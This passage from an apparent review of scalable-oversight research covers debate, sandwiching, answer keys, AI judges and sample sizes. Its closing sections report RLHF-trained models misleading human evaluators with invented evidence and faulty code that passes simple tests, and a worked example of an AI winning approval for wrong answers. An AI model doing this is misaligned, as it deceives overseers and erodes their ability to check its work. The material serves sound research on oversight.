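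Akbir Khan, who has run debate experiments, disputed that truth has this advantage when a judge hears only one side. Khan could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A non-expert might accept either argument alone but would have to choose between them in a debate. If w can be as high as c, training gives the adviser no incentive to tell the truth. In reply, Roger agreed that debate would probably work better for very capable AIs, but thought that only experiments could show when and on which tasks the difference starts to matter.

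The commenter who defended consultancy also argued that if the adviser in open consultancy can choose its answer, the AI in the debate should be able to as well, and the judge should know which answer it chose. Otherwise the comparison is unfair, because the judge in open consultancy starts with a strong clue that the judge in the debate doesn't have.

### The first sandwiching experiment

Bowman and colleagues used the simplest possible protocol in their sandwiching experiment: they let people chat with the model however they liked. One group of five people answered specialised exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and another group of five answered questions about short stories. Everyone answered 100 four-choice questions with the model and then a different 100 without it.

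| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People chatting with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90% | 94% |

People using the model were more accurate than either people or the model alone. They beat the model by about 18 percentage points when the researchers asked it each question directly, and by about 10 when the researchers had it reason through each question 20 times and used the best-rated attempt. The model's accuracy on its own therefore depends on how researchers prompt it, and those who prompt it carelessly will make their protocol look better.

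Average confidence rose from 54% to 80% on the exam questions and from 38% to 75% on the story questions. Calibration error doubled from 6 to 12 percentage points on the exam questions but fell from 17 to 7 on the story questions. Someone looking only at confidence would have concluded that both were equally clear successes.

Bowman and colleagues left one participant from each group out of the figures for people. These two scored 84% and 89% without the model, and sandwiching requires people who know less than the model. Including them would have made the averages for people alone 63% and 57%. People working alone also could not search the web, so the experiment doesn't show that chatting with the model was better than looking things up.

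### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Bowman and colleagues described several ways participants questioned the model, such as restarting the conversation to see whether it contradicted itself. Recchia and colleagues later examined the transcripts and found little sign that longer questioning helped on the exam questions. People sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they were most accurate when they sent none. Those who restarted the conversation at least once were also less likely to be right. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

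Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have followed a simple strategy, answering the question themselves if they knew the answer and deferring to the model otherwise. The transcripts fit this explanation but don't establish it. People probably ask more about hard questions, so longer conversations would more often end in wrong answers even if the questioning helped.

A short calculation shows that the strategy could have produced the result. Suppose that people either know an answer or guess blindly, and can tell which they are doing. If g is the chance of guessing correctly and s is their accuracy alone, the share of answers they know is

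k = (s − g) / (1 − g)

If they answer those questions themselves and defer on the rest to an AI with accuracy r, then

Accuracy = k + (1 − k) × r

On the exam questions, s was 57% and g was 25%, so k is 43%. With r at 57%, the strategy gives 76%, close to the 75% that people achieved with the model. The formula assumes that the model was equally accurate on questions people knew and questions they didn't, which probably overstates the result. Even so, it shows that people can score about this much higher than either they or the model would alone, without evaluating any of the model's arguments.

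Recchia and colleagues found no relationship between conversation length and accuracy on the story questions. They argue that the strategy would not have worked on these questions because people had no time to read the story. The formula gives between 72% and 77%, depending on how the researchers prompted the model, which doesn't rule the strategy out. But participants' notes describe asking the model for a quotation and looking it up in the text, a check that was possible only on this task.

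By the same calculation, the judges in the invented example, who are 60% accurate alone on two-choice questions, know 20% of the answers. If they deferred to the AI on the other 80%, they would be right 20 + 0.8 × 75 = 80% of the time, more often than under either protocol. But they would catch the AI's errors only on questions they already knew, or 5 of the 25. That equals A's error-detection rate of 20% and is far below B's 68%. B's error-detection rate is therefore much better evidence than its overall accuracy that its judges were checking the AI's answers.

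The strategy stops helping once the AI can answer every question that its judges can. If the 20 questions that the judges can answer are all among the 75 that the AI gets right, the judges can't correct any of its mistakes, and their accuracy is the same as the AI's, 75%. The advantage that Bowman and colleagues found people had over the model could therefore disappear with better models, even if people questioned them just as carefully.

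### An experiment on questions that judges could not answer

Recchia and colleagues designed their first experiment so that this strategy would not work. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The AI had answered three of the four correctly when asked directly.

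Participants first picked an answer and stated a probability. They then chatted with the AI for as long as they liked and answered again. The researchers gave everyone the questioning methods that Bowman and colleagues' participants had recommended. Before the chat, a random half also read an argument by the AI for each of the two answers, in effect a one-turn debate.

People were right 55% of the time at first and 71% after the chat, which was significantly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting the AI's original answers. The typical probability they gave to the AI's answer rose from 0.53 to 0.81. The chat was a success if judged by people's confidence in the AI or by improvement on their initial accuracy, but not if compared with accepting the AI's original answers.

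The reported figures can be split by whether the AI was right. Each of the 192 participants had one question that the AI got wrong, and 72 ended up with the right answer to it, an error-detection rate of 38%. Tossing a coin would have given about 50%. On the other 576 questions, participants were right about 82% of the time. They therefore caught 72 wrong answers but failed to accept roughly 103 right ones, which is why they scored four points lower than if they had always accepted the AI's answer.

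Even the 38% overstates how well people checked. The researchers read those 72 conversations and found that in 20 of them the AI had supported the correct answer during the chat, although it had been wrong when asked directly. In another 12, the participant had made a slip, already knew the answer, used an outside source or learned nothing useful. In the other 40, people found contradictions in what the AI told them or worked out the answer from several replies.

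The opposing arguments had mixed effects:

| | Both arguments, then chat | Chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 73% | 69% |
| Average shift towards the AI's answer (log-odds) | 1.07 | 1.60 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.376 | 0.329 |

The arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy. The chat-only group was significantly less accurate than the AI. The group with arguments was also less accurate than the AI, but that difference could have been due to chance. People who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong, without a clear loss of accuracy on the questions it got right. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, so it needs repeating.

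The group with arguments nevertheless had the worse Brier score. Recchia and colleagues explain that the groups were similarly accurate, but the chat-only group was more confident in the AI's answers, and these were right 75% of the time. Suppose that one judge gives every AI answer an 80% chance of being right and another gives it 60%. Both would accept every answer and be right equally often. Their average penalties would be:

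| | Says 80% | Says 60% |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| AI wrong | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Overall, AI right 75% of the time | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Overall, AI right 50% of the time | 0.34 | 0.26 |

The more doubtful judge does better on the AI's errors but has a worse Brier score overall, because the AI is usually right. A researcher who used that score alone would have rejected the arguments, even though they seemed to help people catch errors. If the AI were right only half the time, the more doubtful judge would have the better score.

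This may not be the full explanation. Starting from 53%, the average shifts lead to about 77% confidence in the AI's answer with arguments and 85% without. A judge who always said 77% would score slightly better than one who always said 85%. The arguments may also have made people's confidence more uneven, for example by leaving them sure on some questions and torn on others regardless of whether the AI was right. The Brier score penalises that too. (The scores in the experiment are probably on a doubled scale that adds the penalties for both answers. On the scale used for the two imaginary judges, people who were right 73% of the time and always completely certain would score only 0.27.)

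Most of these results appear only in the longer preprint. The version that Recchia and colleagues published in March 2026 treats the experiment as preliminary work. It reports the 69%, 73% and 75% figures, but not the combined 71%, the change in probabilities, the Brier scores or the advantage on wrong answers. It also identifies the chat model as GPT-3.5, whereas the preprint's description of the experiment names both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The published abstract states that the negative results apply only to the simple protocols tested and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general.

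### Human-AI pairs against the better of the two

People and AI together often do worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. They later repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to search for studies, read them and extract the data.

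| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs compared with people alone | +0.64 (370 results) | +0.53 (1,955 results) |
| Pairs compared with the better of the two | −0.23 (370 results) | −0.35 (171 results) |

In both reviews, people on average did better with the AI than without it, but the pair did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Neither review reports the share of experiments in which the pair did worse. Results varied widely, and Recchia and colleagues note that the 2024 review found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023. Using the better of two measured scores also sets the standard slightly too high, because the higher score is more likely to have benefited from luck.

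The 2024 average combines two opposite results. Where people alone did better than the AI alone, the pair beat both (g = +0.46). Where the AI did better, the pair did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same procedure on different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. On bird photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%.

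Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. People who answered what they knew and deferred to the AI on the rest would produce a similar pattern, because those who know more can correct more of the AI's errors. Scalable oversight concerns tasks on which the AI is better than the person, and human-AI pairs did worst on those tasks.

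The 2026 review has weaker evidence on this point than its size suggests. Only 171 of its 1,955 results, about 9%, include a measurement of the AI alone, so for the rest readers can't tell whether people would have done better by deferring to the AI. The experiments that did measure it may also be unusual, and the researchers checked the AI agents' work on only small samples of papers. Leaving out experiments with outlying results reduced the shortfall from −0.35 to −0.20.

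The choice of comparison also affects which features of a system seem helpful. In the 2026 review, AI help improved people's performance over working alone by more when the AI explained its answers. Explanations could produce this result just by persuading people to accept more answers from an AI that was better at the task than they were. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the association as exploratory because experiments with explanations may have differed from those without them in other ways.

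### When people gain on questions the AI gets wrong

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) presents evidence that conversation with an AI can do more than encourage deference. The 667 people in its data answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while chatting with an AI. Alone, they were right 55.5% of the time. After allowing for the difficulty of the questions, the estimated gain in accuracy was 24 percentage points with GPT-4o, which was right 71% of the time alone, and 16 points with a small Llama model, which was right only 39% of the time alone. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, which copying its original answers can't explain.

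They then applied the same analysis to an earlier experiment, in which 1,621 people either worked alone or saw an AI's advice and explanation without being able to reply. The gains in that experiment came almost entirely from people accepting the AI's answer when it was right. On every question the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people who worked alone.

The contrast suggests that being able to question the AI matters, although the two datasets also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. It doesn't show that people in the conversations were detecting errors. Riedl and Weidmann's measure of the benefit of working together includes choosing well between one's own answer and the AI's, so people would add to it by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the AI on the rest. A model that fails a question when asked directly may also get it right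 in conversation, as happened in 20 of the 72 conversations that Recchia and colleagues read. Researchers can separate these cases by recording which answer the AI supported in each session and calculating the error-detection rate from what the judge saw.

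## Choosing questions, answer keys, judges and sample size

Measured accuracy and error detection both depend on the answer key, which can be wrong. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of two-choice questions and the key is wrong on 5% of them, independently of the AI's mistakes. In 100 questions, the key will mark about 9.5 AI answers as wrong, but half of these are right. Protocol B's judges catch 68% of real errors and reject 17% of right answers, so they would appear to catch only 43% of errors. Protocol A's judges would appear to catch 12% instead of 20%. The more accurate the AI, the larger the share of its apparent errors that are errors in the key.

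### Where answer keys come from

| Source of the key | Why judges can't check the answer | How the key can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Text hidden from the judge | They haven't read the text | The question may have more than one defensible answer |
| Expert labels | They lack the expertise | Experts make mistakes and disagree |
| Automatic tests | They can't see or run the tests | Tests can pass faulty work or fail sound work |
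| Planted errors | They don't know where the errors are | Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones |
| Later outcomes | Nobody knows the outcome yet | Luck can make a good judgement look bad |

Michael and colleagues asked judges questions about stories the judges could not see. They kept only questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and that everyone got right with unlimited time. Even so, debaters who had read the stories rated the official answer as completely arguable 10% of the time and incorrect 3% of the time. Counting arguable answers as half right, the researchers estimate that a perfect judge would score about 92.5%. They asked judges to identify the answer the question's writer had marked as correct, which gives every question a definite answer but partly rewards guessing what the writer had in mind.

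Expert labels can be much less reliable. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used, difficult test for AI models. They accepted 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Some corrections affected only the worked solution, which doesn't count towards a model's score. The corrections raised models' accuracy by an average of 7 to 10 percentage points overall, and by 30 to 40 points on items with a faulty question or answer. Some of this gain could be circular, because the reviewers used AI models' answers as evidence when they checked the answer key.

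A key for the final answer doesn't show whether the reasoning is sound. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 237 AI-written solutions to physics questions from the same exam. Of the 154 that reached the right answer, 24 contained a reasoning error. A judge who rejects one of those 24 may have found a real mistake but will be scored as wrong. Keys for reasoning are also harder to make. In the same study, separate reviews by physicists and LLMs agreed on 95.6% of final answers, but on only 79.3% of decisions about whether the solution contained an error.

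Automatic tests can reject correct answers as well as accept wrong ones. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems in which a model fixes a reported fault in real software, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. Because OpenAI chose problems that were hard for its model, the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole set, but the 82 flawed problems alone make up 16% of it.

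In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) looked for the opposite fault, tests that accept flawed code. They wrote formal specifications of what correct code must do for the same 500 problems, and found that about a quarter of the fixes by one model that passed every hidden test were still flawed. Adding stricter tests doesn't automatically solve this, because the new tests can depend on details of the official fix. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a project that had to revise or remove such tests for 53 of the 500 problems.

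Researchers who plant errors know where each one is and can choose how many to include. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos and flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments. They revised their own ratings only slightly more often when the AI was wrong (21%) than when it was right (17%). The protocol therefore looks much better if researchers count the errors experts noticed rather than those they acted on. But planted errors may lack the plausible reasoning that accompanies a model's own mistakes. The same problem affects simulated AIs, which were used in 7 of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

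If the answer key is a later outcome, such as the result of an election, neither the judge nor the AI can have seen the answer beforehand. However, even a judge who makes the best possible predictions about events with a 70% chance of happening will be wrong 30% of the time. Researchers therefore need many cases, and a proper scoring rule is more informative than accuracy. They also need outcomes for the answers that judges rejected. A bank that records repayments only on the loans it approved can't tell how many of the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

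### Checking the questions and the key

Before the experiment, researchers should have people like the intended judges answer the questions without help. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants were initially 55% accurate, which implies that they knew about 10% of the answers and guessed the rest. They were 60% accurate on questions where they said they were doing better than guessing, so they had some useful knowledge even on specialised topics.

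A question's wording or answer options can also reveal the answer. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed multiple-choice questions, checks whether a question appears word for word online and whether a model can reconstruct it from the answer options alone. Both checks are also useful when the judges are human, especially if they can search the web. Recchia and colleagues rewrote published questions so that participants could not find them by searching for the exact wording.

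AI judges may have memorised the material. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem description for some SWE-bench problems. Michael and colleagues warn that their public-domain stories are probably in GPT-4's training data. Researchers can test an AI judge without the text or any arguments, and drop any questions it consistently answers well.

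Researchers can check the answer key by asking at least two experts to answer each question without seeing the key or each other's answers. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes ambiguous questions, wrong keys and grading faults, such as marking "4.00" wrong because the key lists "4". Researchers who recheck the questions on which the AI's answer differs from the key should also recheck a random sample of the others, because on two-choice questions, rechecking only the disagreements can only raise the AI's measured accuracy. They should remove faulty questions before seeing the judges' verdicts, since otherwise they could drop questions that lower their preferred protocol's score.

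### Why agreement between judges doesn't replace a key

Without a key, researchers sometimes report how often judges agree with each other. Two judges who accept almost everything will agree on most cases even if neither checks anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

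Suppose two judges each accept 92% of answers, as under protocol A, and agree on 90% of cases. If their decisions were unrelated, both would accept 0.92 × 0.92 = 84.6% of answers and both would reject 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.6%, so they would agree on about 85% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.900 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853) = 0.32. In 100 cases, both judges accept 87 answers, both reject 3, and they disagree on 10. Each judge rejects 8 answers, but the other judge also rejects only 3 of them.

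Kappa can also be misleadingly low when one verdict is rare. If two judges each reject one answer out of 100, but not the same one, they agree on 98% of cases and kappa is −0.01. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of whether programming agents exceed their permissions, reports kappas of −0.01 and −0.02 between an AI judge and people for two rare violations, and attributes them to this effect. For the same reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa and reports two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. For the judges who agree on 90% of cases, PABAK is 0.80 and AC1 is 0.88, compared with a kappa of 0.32. Researchers should publish the underlying counts, because readers can't interpret any of these figures without them.

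Even judges with a kappa of 1 could be wrong, because they could all make the same mistakes. The risk is high when they see the same persuasive argument, or when they are AI models with similar training. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two AI judges' scores correlated at 0.53 with each other but only 0.28 and 0.34 with human ratings. Agreement is still useful before the experiment, because low agreement among the experts writing the answer key suggests that the questions are ambiguous.

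### AI judges that match people's preferences but miss errors

Researchers often validate an AI judge by checking whether it agrees with human raters. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 AI judges on two kinds of task. On MT-Bench, the judge picks the better of two responses, and the key is what human experts preferred. On JudgeBench, the key is which response is objectively correct. The judges matched human preferences 79% to 85% of the time but picked the correct response anywhere from 64% to 96% of the time. Four of them show how little the preference score predicted:

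| AI judge | Matches human preference | Picks the correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 67% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 83% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 96% |

A researcher who looked only at preferences would have considered these judges interchangeable. Norman and colleagues turned off the extended reasoning of several models, including the last two in the table, so those models might do even better in normal use.

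Norman and colleagues also report that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48, which they explain by chance agreement of about one third. But at that rate of chance agreement, kappa would be 0.78. Their 85% excludes cases that people called a tie, but their kappa probably includes them, which would explain much of the gap. Their comparison of preferences with correctness doesn't depend on this calculation.

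Consistency is also a poor test of validity. Qwen 3 8B gave nearly identical verdicts when Norman and colleagues repeated the test, with a reliability of 0.99 out of 1, but it was strongly biased towards one position in the pair and was among the worst judges on JudgeBench. Presenting each pair in both orders reveals this bias.

How well an AI judge appears to agree with people also depends on which human ratings it is compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study in which an AI judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in 51%. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that when people disagreed, combining their ratings into one label often made AI judges appear to match or surpass people.

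AI judges can also be too lenient or too strict. In *SLMJury* (2026), accepting a wrong answer accounted for 60% to 65% of the errors made by the three best small models. By contrast, in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), AI judges agreed with experts on 89% to 98% of the criteria that experts considered unmet but only 22% to 49% of those that experts considered met. Researchers should therefore measure how often an AI judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, using the same kind of question as in the experiment. Giving the judge a reference answer helps only if the reference is complete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that AI judges tend to give wrong answers too much credit when they have no reference, but mark down correct answers that a reference omits.

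### Choosing, paying and training human judges

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used novices. Novices suit a sandwiching experiment, and researchers can recruit hundreds of them online. But they are a poor substitute for the doctors or programmers who will use a protocol at work, because experts know more and may look for different signs of error.

Online recruits may also put in little effort. In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues replaced participants who averaged under two minutes a question or failed more than three comprehension checks. For the second, they hired freelancers who had already completed a short version of the task conscientiously, but at least one still delegated the work to someone else. Researchers should set exclusion rules in advance and apply them without knowing which protocol a judge used, since a tedious protocol may cause more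 people to rush or drop out.

Paying judges for accuracy gives them a reason to check, but there is little evidence here about how much it helps. Recchia and colleagues told a random half of the participants in their first experiment about a possible £6 bonus and found no significant effect. However, participants would receive the bonus only if an AI that imitated their questioning became at least 10 percentage points more accurate, regardless of their own accuracy, and nobody earned it. In the second experiment, the first wave received a flat $17.50 a question, while the second wave could also earn $15 for each correct answer. The instructions changed at the same time, so comparing the waves can't isolate the effect of payment. Randomly assigning the payment scheme would let researchers measure that effect.

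Time limits can also determine the result. Judges may solve the question themselves if they have plenty of time, or have to defer if they have too little. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges had stopped after one round in 25% of the human debates they got wrong, before either debater could answer the other. Requiring a second round would prevent this, but would also slightly change the protocol being tested.

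Judges need enough practice to understand the task, preferably on unscored questions. Feedback after every scored question is harder to justify, because Jones and colleagues found that it can greatly change how far people follow an adviser. If judges outside the experiment will never learn the correct answers, the experiment should give feedback only during practice.

### When to ask for confidence

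Asking judges for their confidence can make them reconsider, so the safest method is to lock their final answer and then ask for the probability that it is correct. Researchers who also want to measure confidence before the AI helps need to collect an answer at that stage too, which brings the risks of the two-step design.

Recchia and colleagues used the judge's probability as the decision, counting an answer as correct if the judge gave it more than 50%. This is simple and keeps the decision from contradicting the probability, but a judge who moves a slider from 49% to 51% counts as having changed sides. In Michael and colleagues' debates, the debaters saw the judge's probabilities after each round and could adapt their arguments to the judge's doubts, so the confidence question was part of the protocol. If researchers suspect that asking about confidence affects the decision, they can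 ask only a random half of the judges and compare the two halves' accuracy.

### How many judgments a study needs

Suppose that researchers want to detect a rise in accuracy from 75% to 80%. They use the usual 5% significance level and want 80% power, meaning that if the rise is real, 80% of such studies will find a significant difference. The number of independent judgments needed in each group is approximately

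n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. With 0.75 and 0.80, this is 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,090 per group. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

For error detection, only the AI's wrong answers count. Detecting a rise in the error-detection rate from 50% to 60% takes about 384 judgments of wrong answers per group. The total depends on how often the AI errs:

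| AI is wrong | Total judgments per group |
|---|---|
| 50% | 770 |
| 25% | 1,540 |
| 5% | 7,700 |

Researchers can include extra wrong answers to reduce the total, and then reweight the results to the AI's normal error rate.

Measuring error detection doesn't always require the larger study, because a protocol may affect error detection much more than overall accuracy. In the invented example, accuracy was 77% with one protocol and 79% with the other, a difference that would take about 6,700 judgments per group to detect. Error detection was 20% against 68%, which would take only about 13 wrong answers per group, or 52 judgments per group with an AI that is wrong 25% of the time. The formula is only rough for such small numbers, but a study designed around accuracy would cost far more and could still miss the most important difference between the protocols.

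### Repeated judges and repeated questions

These calculations assume that every judgment is independent. Eight judgments by one person are not, because a careful judge will tend to do well on all eight. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity, from 0 if judgments by the same person are no more alike than anyone else's to 1 if they are always identical. When different people use each protocol, the required number of judgments rises by a factor of

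1 + (judgments per judge − 1) × intraclass correlation

If each judge makes eight judgments and the correlation is 0.05, the factor is 1.35, which raises the 1,090 judgments per group to about 1,470, from 184 judges. More questions per judge can't fully make up for too few judges. At the same correlation, 20 judges provide at most as much information as 400 independent judgments, however many questions they answer. By the same calculation, this study would need at least 55 judges per group. If each judge uses both protocols on different questions, in random order, differences in skill between judges largely cancel out, although habits from one protocol may carry over to the other.

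Repeated runs of an AI judge raise the same problem. If verdicts on the same question have a correlation of 0.95, eight runs give only about as much information as 1.05 independent judgments.

Results can vary even more between questions than between people. In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, the log-odds that participants gave to the correct answer had a standard deviation of 0.85 between questions and 0.29 between participants, so the variance between questions was almost nine times as large. Hundreds of judges answering the same four questions would therefore show little about how a protocol works on other questions. A comparison of two protocols should use the same large set of questions for both.

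The analysis has to allow for repeated judges and repeated questions. One method is a statistical model with separate terms for each judge and each question. Another is to recalculate the result on many random samples of whole judges or whole questions and see how much it varies. In their main test, Michael and colleagues treated each session as independent, which they admit is not strictly true, because the sessions drew on the same 19 people and some debates covered the same question. They report a p-value of 0.04 for the difference between human debate and human consultancy. If repetition increased the variance by 35%, the p-value would be about 0.08. The real adjustment could be larger or smaller, partly because the same people could judge both protocols. The researchers also ran further checks to support their result.

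### Fixing one primary outcome and interpreting a null result

Measuring trust, confidence, agreement, accuracy and error detection gives researchers five chances to find a difference. If the protocols were identical and the five tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 23%. Researchers should therefore choose one primary outcome and publish it before collecting data, along with the exclusion rules, sample size and planned analysis. For a claim that judges catch more errors, the primary outcome should be the error-detection rate, with a limit on how many more right answers judges may reject. Researchers can report everything else as secondary or exploratory.

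In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 people an AI's answers to 48 questions, and also gave half of them AI-written suggestions for checking those answers. The preregistered analysis found no significant difference in accuracy, which was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without. In the first wave alone, people with the suggestions did significantly worse, while in the second they did slightly better. If the researchers had been free to choose a wave after seeing the results, they could have reported that the suggestions were harmful.

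A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two protocols are equally good. Suppose a study with 100 independent judgments per group finds 77% accuracy under A and 79% under B. The 95% confidence interval for B's advantage runs from about −10 to +14 percentage points, so B could be much better or much worse. Recchia and colleagues' null result is far more informative. They simulated the experiment beforehand to make sure it had 90% power to detect an improvement of about 8 points. The published averages and standard deviations imply an interval from about 3 points worse to 1 point better, which makes a large benefit unlikely, at least for the study's 48 questions.

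To claim that two protocols are equally accurate, researchers must decide in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then show that all plausible differences fall within that margin. If both protocols are 75% accurate and the margin is 5 points either way, this takes about 1,290 independent judgments per group for 80% power. Detecting a 5-point rise takes fewer, at 1,090 per group.

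## Testing with an AI that is rewarded for being believed

In most oversight experiments, nobody has trained the AI to win the judges' approval. If developers later train the AI on people's verdicts, its answers will change, and judges who caught most of its old mistakes may miss the new ones.

In the invented example, judges using protocol B accept 62 of the 75 right answers and 8 of the 25 wrong ones. Suppose they accept 3 of the 20 wrong answers that contain an obvious slip, and all 5 of the others, which come with a persuasive argument. Training rewards accepted answers, so the AI learns to avoid obvious slips. If it can't find the right answers to those 20 questions, it can still get more reward by arguing persuasively for wrong ones.

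| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers accepted (of 75) | 62 | 62 |
| Wrong AI answers accepted (of 25) | 8 | 25 |
| Agreement rate | 70% | 87% |
| Accuracy | 79% | 62% |
| Error-detection rate | 68% | 0% |

The AI is right exactly as often as before and the judges are just as careful, but a developer who tracked only approval would see a 17-point improvement.

### Approval and correctness before and after training

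*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect with real people. It defines correctness as the share of the AI's outputs that are correct, approval as the share that people judge to be correct, and the evaluation error rate as the share of people's verdicts that are wrong. The false positive rate, or false acceptance, is the share of wrong outputs that people approve, which is the same as the over-reliance rate. The researchers calculated this rate only for questions that the AI got wrong both before and after training, so that the rates before and after training cover the same questions.

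In the reading task, 35 freelancers saw a story, a two-choice question about it, and the AI's answer with an argument. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run tests of their own. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and didn't tell people whether the AI had produced an output before or after its training.

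The researchers trained the AI with RLHF. For the reading task, they tried two reward models. One imitated people's verdicts on arguments about such stories, and the other imitated the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots' replies. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

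| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluation error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The AI's correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The researchers highlight rises in false acceptance of 24.1 percentage points for reading with the task-specific reward and 18.3 points for programming. The share of the AI's mistakes that people caught fell from 59% to 35% in that reading setting and from 70% to 52% in programming.

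If correctness stayed the same, the first two rows of the table also show that nearly all the extra approval went to wrong outputs. Under that assumption, the number of wrong outputs approved rose by half the sum of the changes in approval and evaluation error. For every 100 outputs in the reading task, people approved about 11 more wrong ones and 5 fewer right ones with the task-specific reward, and about 8 more wrong ones and 1 more right one with the general reward. For every 100 outputs in programming, they approved about 14 more wrong ones and no more right ones.

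The trained AI's mistakes were harder to spot. It invented more convincing evidence for its answers and contradicted itself less than the original AI did. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the evaluators thought of. Carelessness doesn't explain the result, because people used the full three minutes on the reading task with both AIs and spent slightly longer on the trained AI's programs than on the original's. The result wasn't due to a few gullible people either, since the error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting.

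People's confidence ratings gave no sign of their mistakes. After the AI was trained, they approved more wrong answers with complete confidence on the reading task and with 75% confidence on the programming task. The payment scheme discouraged people from reporting 50%, so Wen and colleagues advise against treating these ratings as true probabilities.

### A dispute over the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and concluded that faults in the training may have caused much of the effect. The stories average about 5,000 tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model reads), but the code gave the AI only the first 482. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and in 86% to 89% of cases the shortened one lacked the information needed to answer the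 question. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the AI's argument, but none of the story. The AI usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, so training could reward little except how convincing the argument sounded.

They then repeated the reading experiment that used the general reward. With the original code, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as before. In a corrected version, they switched to a newer model that could read long texts, gave both it and the reward model the whole story, and asked the newer model to reason before choosing. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

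The correction covers only one of the three settings, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. Their AI became right more often, but nobody measured whether its remaining mistakes became harder to catch. When they withheld the full stories again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the instruction to reason first may have mattered as well as the full stories.

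In a published reply, the original authors say that popular training software often cuts texts short and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They say they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. They also point to debate experiments whose judges couldn't see the story. They stand by their claim that the deception was unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended. The comparison with debate is weak because judges in those experiments could see which quotations were genuine and often heard an opposing argument, while the reward model had neither form of help.

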